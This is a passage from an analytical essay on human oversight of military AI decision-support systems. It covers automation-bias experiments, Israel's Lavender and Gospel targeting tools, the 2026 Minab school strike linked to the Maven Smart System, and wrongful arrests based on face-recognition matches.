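Branwen's argument also doesn't establish how soon anyone will give in to the pressure it predicts. A company that loses business by keeping people involved may have to change quickly or close, but an army can keep a slower process for years because its lawyers, allies or commanders insist on it. An army that wants an autonomous weapon may also build one separately instead of converting its reporting system. The United States has done some of this, with projects to turn jet skis into armed drone boats and to build an aerial drone that can select and attack ships.

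### Human approval in 2026

Nine years after Project Maven began, people still make the final decision to strike. Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Aaj TV's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system, memo says* (2026). The former senior defence official who spoke to DefenseScoop also denied that AI was running the war in Iran. This counts against the idea that every reporting system soon becomes an autonomous weapon.

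However, people do less before that final decision than they used to. When Manson visited Maven's developers and users in 2023 and 2024, their diagram of the process showed people involved at six points. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at another the person's role was becoming supervisory. One officer described accepting the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession.

That makes people less likely to notice an honest error. It also makes misuse easier. An analyst who searches for a target, or an officer who matches a weapon to it, may realise that the attack is wrong and refuse to continue. If software does both jobs, a commander with bad intentions has fewer people to persuade, even though a person still approves the strike.

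American policy doesn't guarantee that this approval will remain. It calls only for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which, as Manson points out, could mean supervision. Donahue expects that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated". If so, it will likely happen first at sea. People involved in the work told Manson that the United States would probably accept more risk from algorithms in a naval war with China than in a city, because a miss at sea would hit water rather than civilians.

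## How well do people check what a machine reports?

People still approve the strikes that the Maven Smart System proposes, but this protects someone the software has wrongly nominated as a target only if the reviewer notices the mistake, which takes more than general caution. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. If 10 percent of the reports on a list are false, a cautious reviewer who rejects three in ten at random will leave a list that is still about 10 percent false.

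### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias takes two forms. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on a wrong report, as when software labels a flour truck as military and the analyst nominates it as a target. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because the software reported nothing. For example, a crew that relies on software to warn of civilians entering the area may assume nobody has arrived because they received no warning.

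Errors of omission are harder to catch, because a reviewer who looks only at what the software reported won't see what it missed. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a similar problem for commanders. In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. If the software has already sorted the information, the commander may never see the alternatives or know there was a choice to make.

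The opposite tendency is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting a machine's advice even when there is evidence that it is better than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) found that people avoided forecasting algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms made better forecasts.

The loss of a Tornado in 2003 shows why it isn't enough to tell people to trust machines less. A Patriot crew shot the aircraft down because they believed a false report. That may not have been automation bias, since the Army had trained the crew to trust the software. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) points out that if procedures demand more trust than a system's accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation and not with the operator's psychology.

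The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own wrong judgement. Distrust may not have been the cause, however. The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending, so they seem more likely to have misread the data than doubted it. Under either explanation, more suspicion of the machine would not have saved the airliner, though it might have saved the Tornado.

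### Friend or enemy?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries to test what makes people take an algorithm's advice. Participants judged from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more and had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft in each. In most of these rounds they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the instructions described its source as either extensively tested or still in testing.

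People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI relied on it the most. They had about a 25 percent chance of changing an answer after AI advice, compared with 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16 percent for those with the most. These differences are modest, and the measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to a source that has supposedly been tested extensively.

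In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

| | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
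| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. The cadets also, sensibly, changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested, whereas this made almost no difference to the public sample.

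The last row probably overstates how much good advice both groups ignored. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. They say they selected rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but their 516 cadet rounds nearly equal the total number of easy rounds with any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 percent = 519). The figure therefore appears to include cadets whose first answer was already right. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the software.

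The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. It also does not establish that military education caused the difference between the cadets and the public, because West Point selects its students and the public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets had also not yet served as officers.

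### Reversing a decision to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave participants nothing to compare the picture with, whereas those in the easier aircraft rounds had a guide. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, the participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but not that its opinions were random.

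| | University laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision about killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Most people changed their minds when the machine disagreed with them, even though its answers carried no information. Its agreement also misled them by raising their confidence in their first answer by about 16 points. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, people changed their identifications in 68 percent of cases when a humanlike robot disagreed and in 65 percent when a plain machine disagreed through a text box.

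Participants didn't defer blindly. They were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, and less likely to abandon a correct answer. They were also in an unusually weak position to check the robot, because they had only a fading memory to rely on, no way to gather more evidence, and no feedback that might have shown them the robot was useless. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real targeting procedures and call for studies of people with military, police or emergency medical experience.

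### Tests with military personnel

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross came closer to real targeting by building a replica of a military decision support system and using it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). The gap was particularly large when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

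This is the best evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever software proposes. But willingness to approve is different from the ability to spot a false target. If participants distrusted the software's good and bad nominations equally, their aversion would lead to fewer strikes but not more accurate ones. Making people as willing to believe software as a human officer is an improvement only if the software is reliable enough to justify it. The abstract, which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces, does report that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky calls the work a single study with clear limitations.

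In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian team (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) asked participants to decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled what was on the screen. In fairly simple scenes, where people felt confident in what they saw, the labels made no significant difference to their choices. This result doesn't support fears that labels will mislead soldiers or hopes that they will prevent mistakes. It also doesn't show whether labels would affect decisions in harder conditions, such as a crowded street at night.

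Studies of more senior officers have mostly measured their attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers trusted AI more when its use was non-lethal, when people kept some control and when there was international oversight. The survey did not test whether they would notice a wrong recommendation.

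### From the laboratory to a real operation

The experiments' results may differ partly because participants had different chances to check the advice. Most people resisted wrong advice when they could compare an aircraft with a guide, but random advice swayed most of those who had only a vague memory to rely on. A military reviewer with fresh video can look at the truck, while one given only a name and a score may have no evidence to check.

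None of these studies gives a rate that could be applied to an army. In the aircraft and drone experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. Software that an army keeps using will usually be right more often, which can make people less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. A reviewer who has seen 200 correct nominations may look less carefully at the next one, and a twelve-minute survey can't reproduce this effect.

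Other features of experiments may exaggerate the problem. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* notes that participants may agree with an AI more readily when their mistakes have no consequences. In real operations, several people, including a lawyer, may also review a target before a commander approves it. The experiments are more useful for showing that people can follow a machine's advice even when it is worthless, and for comparing ways of presenting the same advice.

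### When volume cancels the check

In the earlier example, reviewers who caught 80 percent of the false reports among 1,000 nominations let 20 errors through. Suppose they spent half an hour on each nomination. If software then produces 10,000 nominations, again with 10 percent false, the same reviewers have three minutes for each. If they now catch only 30 percent of the false ones, 700 errors get through.

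| Nominations | False nominations | Share caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | None | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 80% | 200 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 30% | 700 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 98% | 20 |

The hurried review of 10,000 nominations lets through seven times as many errors as the original 1,000 would produce with no review. To get back to 20 errors, reviewers would have to catch 98 percent of the false nominations with a tenth of the time to check each nomination. An army could instead hire ten times as many reviewers, but that would use up much of the labour the software was meant to save.

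These catch rates are invented, but there is some evidence that haste matters. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, first alone and then with automated help. They relied on the automation more when they had less time. This was often sensible, since their accuracy across all conditions rose from roughly 65 percent to 79 percent with the help. But a hurried person may also accept the aid's mistakes. Press reports describe reviews of as little as 20 seconds in Gaza, compared with three minutes in this example.

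Nominating more targets can increase the harm even if every nomination is correct. Shereshevsky compares people who find 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. Armies have often spared lawful targets partly because they couldn't find or attack them all. Even reviewers who caught every error would not replace that limit.

### What makes checking better

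The most obvious remedy is to give people more time. Nadibaidze, in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making*, argues that the presence of a person guarantees little, and that analysts and operators need time and space to deliberate. Rest may matter too. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* found that tired people in an undersea threat-detection task became more confident in their false alarms. But more time helps only if people have a useful way to spend it. Holbrook's participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked, and most still gave in to the robot.

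A reviewer can also make a judgement before seeing the machine's answer. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports a steep fall in face-matching performance when the AI was wrong, and cites preliminary evidence that deciding first reduces this kind of over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate the problem, since participants in both the aircraft and drone experiments gave their own answers first and still over-relied on the AI. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation or showing the AI's opinion only on request. They cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced over-reliance, but participants in that experiment were planning healthy meals.

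Independent evidence should help more, because it can expose an error that the software and the reviewer would otherwise share. If two reviewers each catch 80 percent of 100 false nominations and their mistakes are unrelated, about four get through, but if both look at the same misleading file and miss the same 20, the second review adds nothing. Anna Rosalie Greipl's *Deciding with AI Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025) gives an example of a shared mistake. Software that judges threats by how people move may misclassify a disabled civilian who walks differently, and a reviewer with the same assumptions about normal movement is unlikely to object. Greipl therefore doubts that extra time and similar restrictions will be enough.

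The design of the screen also matters. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not*, participants used software that was right 75 percent of the time to help them choose uncrewed vehicles for missions. Showing how the software had reached its recommendation improved their use of it, but showing its confidence did not. A screen that displays a label and "87 percent" but no reasons may therefore not help people judge whether the label is right.

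Reviewers should also be able to see how old the data is, although experiments that directly test whether this helps are hard to find. A reviewer who can see that a picture of an empty building is six weeks old has a reason to ask for a new one. The date won't help if no newer picture is available or the reviewer is not allowed to wait.

The evidence that training helps is mixed. The West Point result is encouraging, but the survey in nine countries raises the possibility that a short introduction to AI makes people more trusting before longer experience makes them more careful. Experts can also trust algorithms too little. Logg and colleagues (2019), quoted in *Algorithm aversion* on the Jason Collins blog, found that experienced forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

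Skill at the task seems to help people check a machine's answers, though even reviewers who catch its errors can cancel out the gain by overruling it when it is right. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports on about 160 people who matched faces with help from an algorithm that was right 95 percent of the time. On average, they did no better than the algorithm alone. Eight participants corrected both of its errors but also overruled it twice when it was right. Fifteen got every answer right, and those who equalled or beat the algorithm had generally been better at matching faces without help.

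### Why checking doesn't stop misuse

All these remedies help people find out whether a report is true, so they don't hinder someone who wants to misuse a true report. For example, a militia looking for a witness would benefit from a reviewer who could confirm the witness's address.

A different reviewer might ask why the witness is on the list and refuse to approve the attack. The experiments measured how people respond to a machine's advice. They did not test whether people would defy a superior. The approver's motives may matter too. A commenter on Schneier on Security who had read *Black Box Warfare* noted that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

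Better checking can even make misuse more effective. If the agency unmasking 10,000 anonymous critics reviewed the AI's results and caught 80 percent of the 740 wrong names, it would spare about 590 innocent people. The review would not protect the roughly 6,700 critics whom the AI had named correctly, and the agency could pursue them with more confidence that it had the right people.

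## What happened in Gaza and at Minab, where people approved the strikes?

In Gaza and in Iran, software helped choose targets and people approved the strikes. Both campaigns killed many civilians. Some died because a report was wrong, but better software would not have saved those who died because people had decided in advance how many civilian deaths to accept.

### Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

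Most of what the public knows about the Israeli systems comes from two articles by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. The first, in November 2023, described a system called *Gospel*. The second, in April 2024, described *Lavender* and a tracking tool called *Where's Daddy*. That article relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of the targeting.

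Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. The army has discussed it openly, and says it extracts intelligence automatically and gives an analyst a recommendation to compare with the analyst's own findings. Aviv Kochavi, who led the army until January 2023, told the Israeli news site Ynet that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said that in the May 2021 fighting, a new machine produced 100 a day and the army attacked half of them.

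The pace of attack rose too. According to figures the Guardian published in December 2023, Israel struck between 5,000 and 6,000 targets during the 51-day war of 2014, or roughly 110 a day. In the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, it struck 15,000, or nearly 430 a day. Software can't be the only cause of the increase, because Israel's aims were also much wider in the later war.

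Lavender reportedly nominated people. According to Abraham's sources, it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned the characteristics of known militants and looked for them in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit, describes such a system in general terms. Its examples of suspicious characteristics include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

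Somebody has to decide how high a person's score must be to make them a target. Officers reportedly raised and lowered this threshold, and lowering it produced more names.

Where's Daddy then tracked the people on the list and sent an alert when one of them entered a particular place, usually the family home. An officer could then have the house bombed. Lavender did the "find" step of the kill chain and much of target nomination, while Where's Daddy did the "fix" and "track" steps. None of the three systems could drop a bomb, so all three fit the definition of a report-only system.

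### The reported figures and the army's denial

Abraham's sources said that Lavender's list contained as many as 37,000 people at its peak. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then reportedly let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the militant groups have no women in their military wings.

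If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The sources said those wrongly marked included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Checking only a person's sex would have caught few of these mistakes. If one in ten of the 3,700 were women, for example, the check would have removed 370 people and left 3,330.

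Even the 90 percent figure may be too high. It measures affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. One source said the people who trained Lavender used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. A reviewer who used the same loose definition would have counted some wrong identifications as correct.

The army rejected much of this account. It said it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and assess the expected military advantage and harm to civilians. It also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

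Part of the disagreement is about what the software does, and the denial looks weak on that point. In a lecture at Tel Aviv University in early 2023, the head of data science at Unit 8200 described a tool that started from known militants and searched for others who resembled them, and said the army had used it in 2021. The rest of the disagreement is about how officers used the output. A database for cross-referencing becomes a target list if officers treat it as one, so the official description of the rules and the officers' accounts of their own work could both be accurate. Accounts from six anonymous officers can't establish how every unit behaved, and the army hasn't released records that would settle the question.

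### Deaths that a perfect list would not have prevented

Before the war, according to Abraham's sources, the army reserved strikes on private homes for senior militants, and officers had to build a case against each one by hand. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, commanders extended these strikes to all members of the military wings, whatever their rank. This decision created the demand for Lavender, because officers could not name tens of thousands of people quickly enough by hand.

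Commanders also raised the number of civilians they were willing to kill. The sources said that in the first weeks officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. A New York Times investigation of December 2024, drawing on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, found that an order issued on the day of the Hamas attack let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. In earlier conflicts, officers had often needed to conclude that no civilian would be hurt, and had rarely been allowed to risk ten or more. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said that it had continued to act lawfully.

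In a hypothetical calculation, an army bombs the homes of 1,000 people whom software has marked as junior militants, and every strike kills as many bystanders as the rules allow.

| Share of people wrongly marked | Bystanders allowed per strike | Wrongly marked people killed | Bystanders killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 100 | 15,000 |
| 0% | 15 | 0 | 15,000 |
| 10% | 0 | 100 | 0 |

These figures are maximums, and most real strikes would have killed fewer people than the limit allowed. But the comparison shows that the death toll depends much more on the limit than on the error rate. Making Lavender perfect would save the 100 people wrongly listed as militants, but the 15,000 bystanders would still die, 1,500 of them beside a militant instead of someone wrongly listed.

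Other choices added to the harm. The sources said officers preferred to attack junior militants at home because it was easier than finding them during military activity, and that the army often used unguided bombs on them to save its expensive precision weapons. Where's Daddy, which could report a man's arrival at home, was useful for killing families because its users had decided to bomb homes. Such a tool could presumably have helped officers wait until he left.

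Software also helped apply the limit. Abraham's sources described a program that estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number who had lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents thought to have left. If half of them had gone, a house that normally held ten people counted as holding five. The estimate might have been about right on average but badly wrong for a house where nobody had left and displaced relatives had moved in, so an officer trying to obey the limit could exceed it without knowing.

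The alerts also went out of date. Hours could pass between a man's arrival and the bombing, and one officer said they had often bombed a house when the man wasn't there. A fresh check of his location would have prevented these deaths if the officers had then called off the strike.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once been inside the base. Satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016, according to Air Force Times. The school had a website and was active on social media.

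American intelligence records still showed the school as part of the base. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, created the coordinates for the strike using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Human Rights Watch, citing the New York Times. In March, investigators did not fully understand how the old data had reached Central Command, according to the New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*.

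In 2019 an analyst noted in a digital intelligence tool that the site looked different, but that tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes the entry as a note that nobody ever saw. The analyst did what a human check is supposed to do, but the finding was of no use to the people who chose the targets seven years later.

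People reportedly had another chance to catch the mistake shortly before the strike. The Pentagon's software for developing targets contained alerts about old intelligence. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that people had ignored repeated warnings to verify the old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency", and the sources believed this had contributed directly to the strike. If they are right, the reviewers had a general reason to doubt the label, even if nothing on the screen mentioned a school.

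The missiles seem to have worked as intended. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly struck the school and 12 structures in the neighbouring compound. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact". That rules out a stray missile or a blast that spread from the base, but it doesn't mean that anyone knew the building was a school.

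At least 157 people died in Minab, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Airwars (2026) identified the victims individually and partly reconstructed their family trees, grouping siblings together and parents with the children killed alongside them. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), an account of the UN mission's report, gives the same total and also cites the city prosecutor's count of 156. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and some early reports gave 175.

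### What Maven did in Iran

Klare reports that the military relied on the Maven Smart System to select targets in this war. The system cut planning from hours or days to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

Accounts of what Anthropic's Claude contributed are harder to reconcile. The Decoder says that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The difference may be mostly in wording, since a point of interest becomes a target when an officer nominates it. But American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the same 24 hours. Either they attacked nearly everything the software suggested, or some reporters have confused the number suggested with the number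 struck.

Nobody outside the military has been able to establish exactly what role the software played in targeting the school. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the building as a target. The Washington Post (2026) confirmed that the school had been on the target list, but Central Command declined to discuss AI's role with the newspaper. Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the company's software had been used to select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA.

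### Was it the people or the software?

In March, officials told reporters that people were to blame and that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike. They called the strike a common, though sometimes devastating, kind of wartime error. A good deal of evidence supports this. The label was wrong before anyone put it into Maven, because people had failed to update the record and to link the analyst's tool to the target database. Semafor adds that human reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

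Later accounts of the military's internal review give the software a larger role. They describe Maven recommending the site and officers trusting the recommendation too much. The military has not released the review, so it is unclear whether Maven detected something at the site or passed on an old entry from the target database. Passing on an old entry would be a much more ordinary failure, because a program that ranks existing entries treats them as correct and can put a school on the list while working as designed.

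Both accounts could be true, because the officials were explaining where the false information came from, and the later accounts explain why nobody stopped it. Maven may even have made the old label more convincing. A map that combines many sources can seem complete, so a user who sees no school on it may make an error of omission by concluding that there isn't one.

The United States had time to check the school before the strike. The school had been in the same place for years, and the United States chose the day the war began, so someone could have looked at a new picture the week before. The speed of the campaign probably still mattered if officials skipped checks for expediency. Semafor's sources said that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that comparing them with older images would have revealed the change. It is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison.

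Lewis and Ilachinski proposed in 2022 that software should make this kind of comparison automatically and flag the changes. Such software would also be report-only, and it might have saved the children at Minab. But the reported warnings about old data came from report-only software too, and people ignored them. The freedom to reject a machine's report protects civilians when the report wrongly identifies a target, but it also lets people reject a correct warning. A system that could block a strike until somebody verified the data would have been harder to ignore, though the people in charge could still have switched it off.

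The Pentagon had also cut the programs that were supposed to prevent such mistakes. It had expanded them under a plan adopted in 2022, partly in response to the Kabul drone strike of the previous year, but Amnesty International USA says the Trump administration slashed them after taking office in 2025. The cuts left fewer people with a reason to check the target, and more staff might have insisted on a new image or asked what the building was now used for. But the wrong label had survived for more than two years while the programs were still growing, so it is far from certain that a full staff would have found it.

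### The unpublished inquiry

A US official told AP (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that missiles had hit the school site. But President Trump at first blamed Iran. He later suggested that Iran had Tomahawk cruise missiles, the type that hit the school, though Iran is not known to have any.

Within two weeks a preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault, and the military opened a formal investigation that officials expected to take months, according to Michigan Public (2026). A general from outside Central Command led it. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command had held it since, Egypt Independent reports. In May the head of Central Command conceded only that the strike "correlated" with an American missile. Stewart and Ali (2026) report that in July more than two dozen senators demanded that the administration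 release the findings within a week.

When the UN mission reported in mid-September, more than six months after the strike, the Pentagon had not published its findings or formally accepted responsibility. The mission's requests for information and meetings went unanswered, so it had to rely on interviews, satellite images, photographs, video and the work of outside organisations, none of which can show what appeared on an officer's screen.

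The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's conclusion that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had acted with "the requisite mental element of recklessness". Recklessness roughly means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. In the terms used for the flour truck, this is grave carelessness rather than misuse, because there is no public evidence that the people who approved the strike knew they were attacking a school.

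Human approval was supposed to ensure that someone could be asked why an attack went ahead. At Minab, someone must have approved the strike, and probably several people did. But as long as the military keeps their names, the review and Maven's records secret, that accountability does very little for the people who died.

### What would have happened without the software?

Outdated information can lead to a strike on the wrong building even when no AI is involved. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to nominate a Yugoslav military supply agency a few hundred metres away, but had worked out its position with a flawed method and outdated maps. The databases that should have protected the embassy still listed the address it had left about three years earlier. An intelligence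 officer raised doubts about the target by telephone, but the strike went ahead.

The close similarity to Minab, including a warning that had no effect, suggests that the Minab strike could easily have happened without Maven. The United States had the missiles, the wrong label and a reason to attack the base, and planners working by hand from the same database could have chosen the same 13 buildings.

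Maven most likely affected the number of targets and the time spent on each. If the school was the only such mistake among the first day's 1,000 or so targets, the error rate that day was 0.1 percent, a hundredth of the rate reported for Lavender. At the same rate, the more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days would include about 13 similar mistakes. Nobody has shown whether the real rate was higher or lower. But the number of such mistakes will tend to grow with the number of targets, because processing old records faster doesn't make them more accurate.

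Gaza is different, because the software seems to have been necessary for some of the harm. Israel could have bombed Gaza heavily without Lavender, and many people would have died in any campaign with such high limits on civilian deaths. But it could hardly have used the old method to list tens of thousands of low-ranking men within weeks and learn when each of them went home. The army already had the aircraft and bombs to reach these men, and finding them had been the bottleneck. Israel was in the same position as the militia in the witness example.

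The 20-second reviews were at least partly a choice, since the software did not require them and there was a workable alternative. At half an hour each, 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours, or about 23 eight-hour days for 100 analysts. That is slow for an army in a hurry, but a large intelligence service could have managed it. The hurried human reviews added little to the accuracy of the list, and one officer told Abraham of adding no value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval.

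Human decisions still added greatly to the harm. People set Lavender's threshold, extended the strikes to junior militants, chose to bomb them at home, and decided how many of their relatives and neighbours could die. Reviewing the names more carefully would not have changed these decisions, because the reviewers were carrying them out. Some of these decisions may have been misuse, depending on whether the officials who made them knew that the resulting attacks were unlawful, which Israel denies. At Minab, by contrast, a careful reviewer with one recent photograph could probably have saved everyone in the school.

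## What harm can a report do when no weapon is fired?

People died in Gaza and at Minab because somebody fired at a place that software had helped select. A report can also do serious harm when nobody fires anything. It may lead police to arrest the wrong person. People who think a system is watching them may stop reading or saying certain things. A government that believes a rival can find its nuclear missiles may get ready to launch them, even if the rival has no plan to attack.

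### Arrests on a face match

Face-matching software compares a picture, often a still from a security camera, with a database of faces and returns the people who look most similar. It only reports, and police departments generally tell officers to treat its results as leads and find other evidence before making an arrest.

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined whether officers follow that rule. The newspaper identified 75 departments that used the software, but only 23 supplied records detailed enough to judge. Fifteen of those 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policy. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

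Nobody knows how many such arrests were mistakes. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), list 14 people whom American police wrongfully arrested after a false match, and the ACLU of Florida put the number at 15 in June 2026. These are minimums, because police rarely disclose that they used the software. The number of searches is also unknown, so nobody can calculate an error rate. Police credit the software with helping to solve many difficult cases, including the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In that investigation, federal agents backed up the matches with phone location data and social media posts.

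In the known wrongful arrests, a simple check would usually have cleared the person.

| Person arrested | What police could have checked |
|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey, 2019 | DNA and fingerprints from the scene, which pointed to someone else |
| Michael Oliver, Detroit, 2019 | His arms, which had full tattoo sleeves |
| Kimberlee Williams, Oklahoma, 2021 | Social media posts that placed her in Oklahoma during thefts in Maryland |
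| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | Her pregnancy, which was in its eighth month |
| Jason Vernau, Miami, 2024 | Bank records of the ordinary $1,500 cheque he had cashed |
| Trevis Williams, New York, 2025 | His height and weight: eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |

The software correctly identified Vernau as the man in the video, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip, so a more accurate algorithm would not have helped him. He spent three days in jail over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque that he had nothing to do with.

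Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail after face-matching software linked her to a theft. A bank investigator had emailed a picture of the thief to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran it through the software and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that the identification came from facial recognition, but not who had done the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" the thief as a suspect in the first county's case, so detectives there could not have learned from the message that the identification began with software.

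Officers often check a match with a witness, but the match tends to influence the witness's choice. They put the matched person's photograph in a line-up, and the witness picks it because the software chose someone who looks like the culprit. According to Yu and Wessler, this contributed to at least seven of the wrongful arrests.

In St. Louis, the software suggested Christopher Gatlin from a blurry picture of a man in a hood and mask. Detectives then showed a line-up to the victim, a security guard who had suffered a brain injury in the attack and said he remembered almost nothing. He first pointed to another man, then switched to Gatlin after a detective encouraged him to imagine the remaining two men in a stocking cap. The lead detective later agreed in court that this was not a reliable way to identify a suspect. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor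 while on release.

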